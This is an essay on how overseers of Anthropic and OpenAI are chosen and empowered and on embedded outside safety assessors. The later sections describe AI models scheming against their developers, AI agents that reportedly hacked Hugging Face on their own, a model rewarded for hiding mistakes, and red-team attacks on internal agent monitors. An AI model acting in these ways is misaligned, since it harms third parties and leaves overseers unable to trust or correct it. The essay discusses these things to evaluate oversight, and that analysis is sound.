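| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

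The other three directors are elected by general vote, so the founders effectively choose them. The Trust isn't entirely free in its choices either, because one of the four seats it fills carries an additional approval requirement, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen new members by majority vote, and they must now give the board's nominating committee advance notice. Terms last one year, and trustees can renew them without limit. In October 2026 the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair and the only one remaining from the original five; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. One seat was empty. Self-selection makes it hard for the company to fill the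 Trust with friends, but it also means that passive trustees could go on choosing passive successors. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the design "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

Accounts differ on whether the Trust can block anything directly. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in German, states that the Trust can block important decisions under terms Anthropic has not disclosed. Anthropic's 2023 account mentions only a right to advance notice of actions that could significantly alter the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the forum writer loops, gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example. Advance notice gives the Trust time to work through its directors, but it is not a veto. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO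 reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the S-1 also states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. An unpublished agreement may contain a veto, but outsiders have no good reason to rely on one.

The Trust has a more direct safety role under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Since April 2026 it has had to approve the external reviewers for risk reports, so management can't pick a lenient one on its own. But the Trust doesn't approve the model itself, and a damning review wouldn't automatically stop a release. The Trust gets closer to a veto when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on comparisons with other developers, because it must then approve the risk report itself.

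### Is the Trust powerless?

Critics doubted the Trust long before the share sale. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic had not published the size of the supermajority required. The company and certain long-standing stockholders could also go to court to enforce the trust agreement. If investors could vote to remove the Trust, the trustees might never dare to do anything investors disliked.

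Anthropic had disclosed that the supermajority rule existed and called it a "failsafe". The required supermajorities would rise as the Trust gained more seats. Anthropic's reasoning was that the Trust was an experiment, and that a badly designed body with permanent control over the board could do a lot of damage. This is a reasonable argument for having a failsafe, but it doesn't justify keeping the threshold secret.

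The 2026 documents rebut part of the charge. The Trust has the right to elect and remove a majority of the board, and its stock has no expiry date. After the share sale, Amazon owned about 14.6% of Anthropic and Google about 13.4%, both in Class N stock, which has no general vote. Public shareholders together can never have more than 49.9% of the general vote. Before the sale, loops read the company's charter and found no way for other stockholders to override the Trust. For example, converting the Trust's special stock into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent. Any means of dismantling the Trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

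The S-1 helps less with the founders. If Mowshowitz is right that they and the employees can together overrule the Trust, the main threat to its independence now comes from insiders rather than outside investors. Those insiders include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei, who are both founders and directors. Part of the Trust's job is to check the founders, and it can't do that very well if they can remove its powers. Someone who trusts the founders more than investors may still find this arrangement reassuring.

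The founders do face some obstacles. They need the support of employees, who may well care about safety, and they have to agree among themselves. If a majority can't agree on how to use their special share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. The share disappears if the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

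The Trust has also been slow to use the power it has. Jay Kreps, one of the directors it had chosen, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by stockholders. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tie if he had no conflict of interest. The Trust therefore lacked a working majority on the board for more than four months, though the trustees could have restored it by appointing someone.

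The Trust can replace most of the board, so calling it "powerless" goes too far. But it acts slowly, and its power probably lasts only as long as the founders and employees tolerate it.

### Five days before a launch

Suppose a model is due for release on a Tuesday. The Thursday before, evaluators discover that it can guide a novice through a difficult step in making a dangerous pathogen. Every earlier model got that step wrong. A competitor is about to launch a similar model, and the chief executive wants to go ahead, believing that the filters will catch such requests.

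At OpenAI, the finding should go to the Safety Advisory Group. The group might recommend a delay, but the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the management decision and could still choose to launch.

Someone now has to tell the SSC about the pathogen result. Company leaders are supposed to brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, but they may have done so last week, before anyone knew about the result. No published rule requires them to brief it again before Tuesday. Kolter will see the result if it goes to the company's directors, but management may not plan to update them until after the launch. The committee also meets regularly with safety staff, so one of them might call him if they were brave enough to go around the chief executive.

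If Kolter does find out, the committee can order a halt even if OpenAI's framework would permit the release. The members would have to meet over a weekend, and if they split, the three who also sit on the company's board could decide the matter. The chief executive could then ask the Foundation's full board to reverse a halt, and no public rule establishes whether the board may do so.

It is also unclear what happens if the committee hasn't finished its review by the planned launch date. An approval right should mean the company can't launch without approval, but the unpublished contract might treat silence as consent or an earlier approval as final. Kolter's testimony suggests that the committee's requests for more data have delayed releases, at least when it made them before its final review.

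If Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) refuses to approve a launch, it stops for now. Anthropic has published no rule for what happens next, and the chief executive could try to appoint a new RSO. If the RSO approves the launch, the board and the Trust would ordinarily learn of the decision only afterwards.

Citing the competitor could change this, because a risk report that relies heavily on what other companies will do anyway needs approval from the board and the Trust. A chief executive in a hurry therefore has a reason to leave the competitor out of the report and rely on the filters instead. There may be no new analysis at all unless somebody decides that this model is significantly more capable than earlier ones.

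If a worried director heard about the finding on Saturday and called a board meeting, the board could normally tell the chief executive to wait. But Frazier told Stokel-Walker he didn't think he had seen an explicit mandate for deferring to the board on this kind of decision. Anthropic's directors must also balance stockholders' interests against the public's, while OpenAI's would have to ignore stockholders' interests. If the board as it stood in October had split 3–3, the chief executive would have decided, unless wanting to launch the model counted as a conflict of interest.

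The Trust could, in theory, remove any of its directors who voted to launch and appoint others who would vote to stop. The trustees would have to hear the news, agree by majority, find willing candidates and get a new board meeting called, all by Monday night. After what happened at OpenAI in 2023, few trustees would want to try this over one model. The Trust is more likely to prevent the launch if it chose directors months earlier who insist on hearing about late test results.

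Both companies could close most of these gaps by publishing a rule that a serious new finding cancels any earlier approval, goes to the overseers within a day, and holds the launch until they respond. This would cause some unnecessary delays when a finding turned out to be wrong. It would also tempt managers to stop testing early to avoid findings that could delay the launch, so the rule would need to require a final round of tests on the exact version the company plans to release.

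## Choosing overseers who have academic and commercial ties

The power to delay a launch is useful only if overseers can understand the evidence and are willing to upset the company. The people who understand frontier models best have usually worked for an AI developer, taken research funding from one, or founded a company that sells to one. Someone without such ties may have to rely on the developer's staff to interpret test results.

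This problem has grown as researchers have left universities. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reported that almost 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee includes two AI researchers with long-standing ties to the industry. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has drawn mostly on other fields, and after Paul Christiano left in April 2024, none of the remaining trustees had technical expertise in AI. They had fewer ties to AI companies but were less able to check Anthropic's technical claims themselves.

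### Kinds of tie

A conflict of interest is a tie that gives an overseer a reason to favour or disfavour the company, whether or not it changes the overseer's judgement. Pay and shares are the most obvious examples. Shares in the developer give an overseer a reason to allow a launch, while shares in a competitor give a reason to delay it.

A startup that sells to developers creates a more complicated conflict. Many safety researchers have founded companies that test or protect AI models, whose natural customers are the developers. A founder who also oversees one of those customers has a reason not to anger it. The founder might also ask for more of the testing that the startup sells, which could earn the founder money while also making the model safer.

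Research grants and computing credits usually go to a university rather than to a person, so conflict rules often miss them. In March 2025, OpenAI announced NextGenAI, a programme offering $50 million in grants, computing funds and access to its models to 15 institutions, including Harvard, MIT and Oxford. A grant like this may pay the salaries of half a professor's lab. Losing access to a model can also end a research project that other funding couldn't save.

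Professors want their students to get good jobs, and AI developers offer some of the best. A professor whose former students work at a developer may hear about problems there sooner than other outsiders. The professor may also hesitate to embarrass those students or make it harder for later students to get hired.

A former employee may still own shares, have signed an agreement limiting criticism, or want to defend decisions made while they worked there. The hope of a future job is harder to deal with, because there is nothing to disclose until somebody makes an offer.

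Family ties and friendships matter too, because the AI safety field is small. When the charitable funder Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that its head, Holden Karnofsky, shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. The Amodeis now run Anthropic, and Christiano helps oversee OpenAI. There was nothing wrong with sharing a house, but a disclosure form that covered only money would have missed these ties.

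### Zico Kolter and Adam D'Angelo

Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the SSC, co-founded Gray Swan AI, which sells tools for testing and protecting AI models, and is its chief technical adviser. He also has a post at the engineering company Bosch. SecurityWeek's *Who is Zico Kolter?* reports that he was close enough to OpenAI's founders to attend the company's launch party in 2015.

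Gray Swan has worked with OpenAI while Kolter has chaired the committee. OpenAI's safety documentation for o3-mini, released in January 2025, describes tests in which people used Gray Swan's public testing site to try to break the model's safeguards. The amount OpenAI paid for this work, if any, isn't public. Kolter probably owns shares in Gray Swan, as founders usually do, but neither he nor OpenAI appears to have published the size of any stake.

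This tie matters because the committee may have to judge whether OpenAI has tested a model enough, and some of the tests may come from its chair's company. Kolter could recuse himself from such decisions, but OpenAI has not published any arrangement for him to do so. OpenAI announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy in March 2024 but does not appear to have published it, so outsiders can't tell whether it covers a director's startup.

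Nothing in Kolter's record suggests that he has gone easy on OpenAI. In 2023 he co-wrote a paper describing an automated way to break the safeguards of ChatGPT and its competitors. His committee has also delayed releases, by his own testimony. In an Associated Press profile republished by SecurityWeek, Nathan Calvin of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, one of OpenAI's sharpest critics, said that Kolter "seems like a good choice to be running this". Calvin's endorsement is significant because OpenAI had subpoenaed him at home, but he was judging Kolter's background, not his dealings with Gray Swan.

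Adam D'Angelo's position on the committee is different, because his company is both a customer and a competitor of OpenAI. He co-founded the question-and-answer site Quora and has long been its chief executive. Quora runs Poe, an app that sells access to chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Because Poe benefits from new OpenAI models but competes with ChatGPT for subscribers, D'Angelo has a commercial reason to want OpenAI's models released and another to want ChatGPT to do less well.

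It is hard to predict which of these would matter more in a particular decision. D'Angelo was one of the four directors who removed Sam Altman in November 2023, and the only one who stayed on the board, so he doesn't seem afraid of the chief executive. OpenAI has not published a rule for when he must leave a discussion that could affect Quora.

### Paul Christiano

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became the independent evaluator METR. He was a trustee of the LTBT, the oversight body of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, until April 2024, when he took a post at the US government's AI Safety Institute. When the OpenAI Foundation appointed him to the SSC, it described him as "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate.

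Christiano is still a senior technical adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where, according to the announcement, he will recuse himself from all model evaluations and all matters related to OpenAI. This protects the government from his tie to OpenAI. The announcement mentions no equivalent recusal at OpenAI, for example from decisions about models that his government colleagues have tested.

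Christiano disclosed more when members of the public questioned him in the comments under the forum version of his statement, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*. He wrote that he has no OpenAI equity and had none when he joined the government. He also confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard leaving agreement, which limited criticism of the company, and that he had never said so publicly. OpenAI released most former employees from that restriction in 2024.

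Some commenters took Christiano's years of silence about the agreement as a sign that he might not speak up when it mattered, though one of them later found his explanation "pretty reasonable". Another critic, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, argued that ties to the company had led safety researchers, including Christiano, to behave with low integrity. Another commenter, who thinks technical work for OpenAI is unethical, still trusted Christiano in particular to resign and explain why if the role turned out to be useless.

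Christiano answered that the world should judge OpenAI and other developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That seems like a good standard for overseers too, but most of the committee's work is confidential, so outsiders have little to judge an overseer by except the overseer's ties.

### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic has the clearest published rule on overseers' financial stakes. When Ben Bernanke joined the LTBT in July 2026, Anthropic said the trustees own no shares in the company, take none of its profits, and are paid "only for their time and service". It has repeated the ban on financial stakes when announcing other trustees. The rule removes the strongest financial motive to favour the company. OpenAI has published no equivalent rule for the SSC.

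Two early trustees left because of other roles. According to a company update quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Jason Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to prevent conflicts with the RAND Corporation's policy work. Matheny runs RAND, a research organisation. Christiano left four months later for his government post. The departures suggest that the trustees took conflicts seriously, but the Trust lost two of its five original members in less than a year.

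The case of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, is more troubling. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that he had joined the Trust, which oversees the company. Less than seven months later, on 4 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* that he was to become an Anthropic executive. There appears to be no public account of when he and the company began discussing the job, or whether he stayed out of the Trust's work during those discussions.

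There is no evidence that Cuéllar did the company any favours as a trustee. The larger problem is that future trustees who can't own shares can still hope for a well-paid job, and his move gives them a recent example of someone getting one.

Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined the Trust in October. He had been the senior adviser on generative AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, where he helped secure access to models including Anthropic's Claude. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that he left that role less than three weeks before the announcement but stayed on the faculty's generative AI committee. If that committee discusses which company's models to buy, he would have an obvious reason to recuse himself. This conflict is a bigger problem for Harvard than for Anthropic, since one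 university's business is a small part of Anthropic's revenue.

The published rule also does not mention a trustee's employer, although Matheny resigned because of his employer's work. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs a global health charity, and Richard Fontaine runs a think tank. In October 2026, Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a fund that would give money to philanthropic organisations. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) cites reports that the company could be worth more than $2 trillion, which would make the fund worth about $100 billion. Nothing suggests that either man's organisation will receive any of it. But a trustee whose employer received money from the fund would have a new reason to care about Anthropic's share price, even without owning shares.

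Trustees may also take part in the company's work. Anthropic said Bernanke would contribute to its economic research. This might help him understand the company, but it would make him less detached if the Trust had to judge that research. The unpublished trust agreement may contain rules on recusal or on trustees' employers.

### Do ties change judgements?

Much of the best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare many similar studies with different funders. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a Cochrane systematic review, covered 75 papers that each compared drug or device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other funding.

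Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their conclusions matched their results less often, so an overseer has good reason to read the data and not just the summary of a risk report.

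Companies may mostly sponsor trials of products they already expect to succeed, which would explain part of the difference. Differences in the usual measures of study quality didn't explain it, and on one of those measures, keeping patients and doctors unaware of who got which treatment, sponsored studies did slightly better. The evidence was too thin to tell whether sponsored studies find less harm, which is the comparison closest to AI safety. The ratio was 1.37, with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 2.93.

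An overseer votes on evidence that other people produce, so research on expert committees may be more relevant. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) examined the votes of nearly 1,400 experts who advised the US drug regulator between 1997 and 2011. Compared with experts who had no financial ties, those with ties only to the company whose product was under review had about 1.5 times the odds of voting for it, and those who had served on an advisory board only for that company had about five times the odds. If an expert with no ties had a 50% chance of voting in favour, the chances for these two groups would be about 60% and 83%.

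Experts who also had ties to the company's competitors showed no clear bias, which may be mildly encouraging about people like Christiano, whose links are spread across the industry. The result is only a correlation. A company probably invites experts onto its advisory board because they already like its products, so some would probably have voted the same way without the invitation.

Ties like these are common among AI academics. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) found that at four leading universities, more than half of the computer science faculty whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. Gnewuch and colleagues (2025) found that the share of papers with industry funding at ten leading AI conferences rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020. The figures are compatible because a professor who took one grant years ago counts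 towards the first but may have written few papers that count towards the second.

None of these studies measured whether ties change decisions about AI safety. That would be hard to study now because there are few overseers and their votes are secret. The medical evidence makes it reasonable to expect some bias on average, but it can't show whether a particular person is biased.

### What each remedy leaves unsolved

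Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and the other remedies depend on it, but it works only if people disclose the right things. *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)* quotes Toner's allegation that Altman never told OpenAI's board he owned the company's startup fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest. OpenAI has said that the arrangement was temporary and that he had no financial interest in the fund. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, Altman should have told the board about the arrangement.

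Honest disclosure can also backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked volunteers to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Advisers who earned more when the volunteers' estimates were accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the estimates were high suggested about $20 if their conflict was kept secret and $24 if they had to disclose it. The volunteers didn't discount the advice nearly enough, so their estimates were highest after disclosure. Estimating the value of coins is very different from making a safety decision, but the result is a reason not to treat a published list of interests as a solution.

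Divestment, or selling the shares, removes the financial motive completely. Dan Hendrycks, another co-founder of Gray Swan, gave up his stake in July 2024 after critics accused him of standing to profit from a California AI safety bill that his organisation supported. Some good candidates would refuse to divest, because a founder's shares in a private startup can be hard to sell and may later be worth a fortune. Divestment also doesn't remove the influence of friendships, former students, or the wish to see one's old company succeed.

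Recusal lets a company keep an expert for most decisions. It works badly when the conflict affects almost everything the committee does, or when the committee is small. If the SSC still has five members, the recusal of Kolter, its chair, would leave Christiano and three members who also sit on the company's board, making the conflict from that overlap worse. The committee could avoid this by appointing more members, or substitutes, who are not on the company's board.

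A cooling-off period could have dealt with a case like Cuéllar's. US law already imposes one on accountants by barring a firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year. A similar one-year gap would have kept Cuéllar out of Anthropic until August 2027. A trustee might still hope for a job after the year was over, but the reward would be later and less certain. A long ban would discourage candidates who need to earn a living.

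The LTBT's renewable one-year terms protect trustees from management but not from pressure within the group. With a longer, nonrenewable term, trustees wouldn't need to please anyone to be reappointed. Federal Reserve governors, for example, serve 14-year terms and can't serve a second full term. But a bad appointment would also last longer, and a trustee could still leave early for a better job, as governors can.

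Overseers could also be paid by an independent source. When Congress created a body to inspect company auditors in 2002, it funded the body through compulsory fees on listed companies, so no single company could cut the budget in retaliation. If AI developers paid into a similar fund, an overseer's salary wouldn't depend on one company's goodwill. The fund wouldn't resolve conflicts of interest from a professor's grants or startup, though, and the industry as a whole could still lobby to keep it small.

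Sometimes the best person available will have a serious conflict of interest. The US Food and Drug Administration can let such an expert join an advisory committee if it needs their expertise enough, but it must publish the financial interest and its reasons for the exception beforehand. AI developers could easily copy this. They could also let the expert explain the evidence to the committee without a vote.

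### A professor under four rules

Suppose a listed AI developer wants to put a professor on its board and its safety committee. She earns $60,000 a year as a consultant to the company. She also owns 8% of a private startup, which she advises without pay. The startup's annual revenue is $10 million, including $900,000 from testing the developer's models. The developer has also given her university $1.5 million for her lab.

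The two big US stock exchanges, Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange, both have rules on which directors count as independent. Under either exchange's rules, she fails if she has received more than $120,000 from the company in any 12 months of the past three years, apart from directors' fees. Her consulting fee is well below that. The startup doesn't disqualify her, because she neither controls it nor works for it. The grant doesn't disqualify her either. Nasdaq's rule covers payments to organisations that a director controls or helps to run, and she doesn't run the university. The New York Stock Exchange's rule also covers payments to organisations where a director is an ordinary employee, but only above $1 million or 2% of the organisation's revenue, whichever is more. If her university takes in $3 billion a year, the grant would have to exceed $60 million to disqualify her.

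She has therefore passed every numerical test, although the board must still decide whether some other relationship compromises her independence.

The US rule for audit committees, which oversee a company's accounts, is much stricter about fees. A consulting fee of any size from the company, whether $60,000 or $60, disqualifies a member. The rule also covers some payments to firms where a member is a partner or executive, but owning 8% of a startup doesn't alone bring payments to it under the rule.

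The US Public Health Service's conflict-of-interest rule applies to researchers with federal health grants. Suppose an overseer who works at a university has one to study whether the developer's model gives safe medical advice. She must tell the university about a consulting fee above $5,000 and about any shares in a private company, such as a startup. A separate grant to her lab doesn't count as her personal interest, since the money goes to the university. The university then decides whether the fee or the shares could directly and significantly affect the research. If so, it must manage the conflict, for example by having someone else analyse the data, and make the details available to the public.

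| Tie | Nasdaq director rule | New York director rule | Audit committee rule | Federal research rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 consulting fee | Passes | Passes | Fails | Must disclose |
| 8% of the startup | Passes | Passes | Passes | Must disclose |
| $1.5 million lab grant | Passes | Passes | Passes | Not a personal interest |

Small changes in her circumstances would alter these results. If she became the startup's chief technology officer, she would fail Nasdaq's test, because $900,000 is more than 5% of the startup's revenue. She would still pass New York's, where the limit would be $1 million. If she gave up consulting the day before she joined, she would pass the audit committee rule, which doesn't count earlier fees. But if the old fee had been $130,000 a year, neither exchange would count her as independent for another three years.

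None of these rules directly governs the overseers in this section, because the SSC belongs to a nonprofit and the LTBT's trustees aren't company directors. In its share-sale filing, Anthropic describes itself as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts even its own board from needing a majority of independent directors, though not from needing an independent audit committee.

The LTBT's published rule would probably stop the professor from keeping her consulting fee, because trustees receive pay only for their service. It would apparently let her keep the startup shares and the grant, since neither is a stake in Anthropic. For a safety committee, the startup is probably the most serious of the three ties, because she could be deciding whether her own company's tests were good enough. A sensible rule would make her sell the shares or stay out of any decision that relied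 on those tests. It would also require someone outside her lab to review the grant, and bar the developer from cutting it while she served.

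## Letting outside assessors work inside the company

Trustees and part-time directors get most of their information about the company from its staff. Outside testers have usually depended on the company in a similar way, because developers gave them little more than a nearly finished model shortly before release. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI started letting some of these testers work inside the companies as embedded assessors.

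### What assessors can see from inside

Apollo Research tests whether AI models scheme against the people who build and use them. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model comes too late, because a misaligned model could do serious damage while only the company's staff are using it. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of a model, which testing the model can't reveal. And models can sometimes tell they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not mean much.

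Apollo's main example is the attack on Hugging Face, a website that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its AI agents had hacked the site on their own. Apollo says a test of the final model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. That seems right, but an embedded assessor might not have caught it either. OpenAI's own staff had more access than any assessor is likely to get, and they didn't prevent the attack.

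Access to training records lets an assessor look for the causes of a model's behavior. Suppose a company accidentally rewards a model for hiding its mistakes. The finished model may look unusually competent, but the training records would show when the mistakes stopped appearing and what the model was being rewarded for at the time. Internal documents can reveal a worrying test result that the company left out of its risk report. Staff can explain why they left it out, and an assessor who follows the release decision can see whether anyone objected.

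Two exercises provide some direct evidence that working inside helps. METR's *Updates* describe a three-week exercise in which one of the evaluator's staff attacked some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In a similar exercise at OpenAI, METR worked with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. A tester who had only the finished model could not have attacked these monitoring systems.

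### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company permanently. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that they would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams and could publish without the company's editorial control. Amodei wanted every frontier developer to do the same, but said Anthropic would start without waiting for the others. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge the same day, promising evaluators "employee-like access".

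Amodei compared the idea to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. The comparison is accurate about where the assessors would sit but overstates their power. US bank examiners work for public agencies that can fine a bank or order it to stop a dangerous practice. The law gives examiners access to the bank's records, and the bank can't remove them for writing a harsh report. Anthropic's assessors are there at Anthropic's invitation, and their main power is to publish what they find.

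Even examiners with legal powers can get too close to the people they supervise. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its bank supervision. He found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks. An AI assessor may spend months in the same office as researchers who share the assessor's interests and worries, and will probably be tempted to defer to them too.

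### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's first embedded partner was the consulting company Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking the models to find weaknesses and testing their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and that many details "are still being worked out".

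METR followed on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic has given the team equipment and workspace, and that the company can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions of certain sensitive information.

OpenAI announced its own pilot on 16 November, with four assessors working on narrower questions. Apollo will check whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests missed during the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, a startup that studies what happens inside AI models, will help monitor and debug training runs.

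The table shows the main terms, with a dash where details are missing.

| Arrangement | Access | Staff | Duration | Payment | Selection of staff | Disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment teams | 6 | Ongoing | No cash, but free use of models | Evaluators should own no Anthropic shares | Anthropic decides what counts as sensitive |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's | – | – | Anthropic pays | Evaluators should own no Anthropic shares | – |
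| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | 6 | 4 months | – | Conflict disclosure | OpenAI's dispute process |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal workings of models in training | – | – | – | Conflict disclosure | OpenAI's dispute process |
| METR at OpenAI | Saved models, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | – | – | No cash, but free use of models | Conflict disclosure | OpenAI's dispute process |
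| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety cases | – | 6 weeks | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | OpenAI approves each person | OpenAI contact, then executives, then the SSC |

Transluce has been unusually open about its terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Its staff can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether they may. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse reasonable requests.

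The pilot lasts only six weeks and starts in early December, so it runs through Christmas and New Year, when many of the people Transluce needs may be away. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a more complete assessment in early 2027, but haven't settled the details.

OpenAI must approve every Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are legitimate checks, but a company could also use them as an excuse to keep out its toughest critics. It would help if Transluce published how many people OpenAI rejected, even without naming them.

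The dispute process is probably the best part of the arrangement. Transluce can escalate access disputes to OpenAI's executives, then to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). It can also go to the committee directly, and the committee will get Transluce's full, unredacted report. This gives the committee a badly needed source of evidence that doesn't go through OpenAI's management first.

### Does OpenAI's pilot keep Altman's promise?

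Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the US public radio network NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thinks talking to employees matters because they can tell assessors what the assessors are missing.

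Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If another employee gets in touch, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who thinks a safety test was rigged would therefore have to let the company know before explaining the problem to Apollo, and probably few would.

Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI had fired Korbak in October, so he is hardly neutral, but he should know from working with the evaluators what access they need.

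OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes protocols for a secure workplace, disputes, conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. OpenAI said that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

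In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but concludes that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He also notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as part of its commitments under the Accord without mentioning that pledge.

The critics are right that the arrangement falls short of what was promised, since few employees need permission to talk to most of their colleagues. Starting small is still a reasonable way to test an arrangement that carries real security risks. The narrow projects may well find important problems, but they can't follow an unexpected lead very far. If Transluce were reviewing a test for deception and found signs that managers had ignored the results, it would need OpenAI's permission to investigate the managers, because it was invited to assess the test.

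*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. That right should at least stop OpenAI from presenting a narrow assessment as a complete one.

### METR's ties to Anthropic

METR is the only organisation with an embedded role at both companies, so its independence matters a lot. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers "No," arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few people, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away.

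METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. It also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant would generally have a conflict of interest after living with or dating someone they were auditing, and thinks METR's staff might have to recuse themselves under a similar rule. This is the strongest part of the essay. METR can reduce the problem by staffing its team inside Anthropic with people who have no close friends there, but its managers' friendships matter too, because the managers control the team's careers.

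The financial ties are weaker. METR relies mainly on donations. It has not taken funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. However, it uses "significant free tokens" from developers, who normally charge for tokens, the pieces of text that models process. Gyges thinks these are worth millions of dollars. They also help with research that METR would want to do anyway, so losing them would hurt METR.

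Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a programme at RAND, which got its money from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Coefficient's main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that everyone understood the money would end up at METR, but admits to having no proof.

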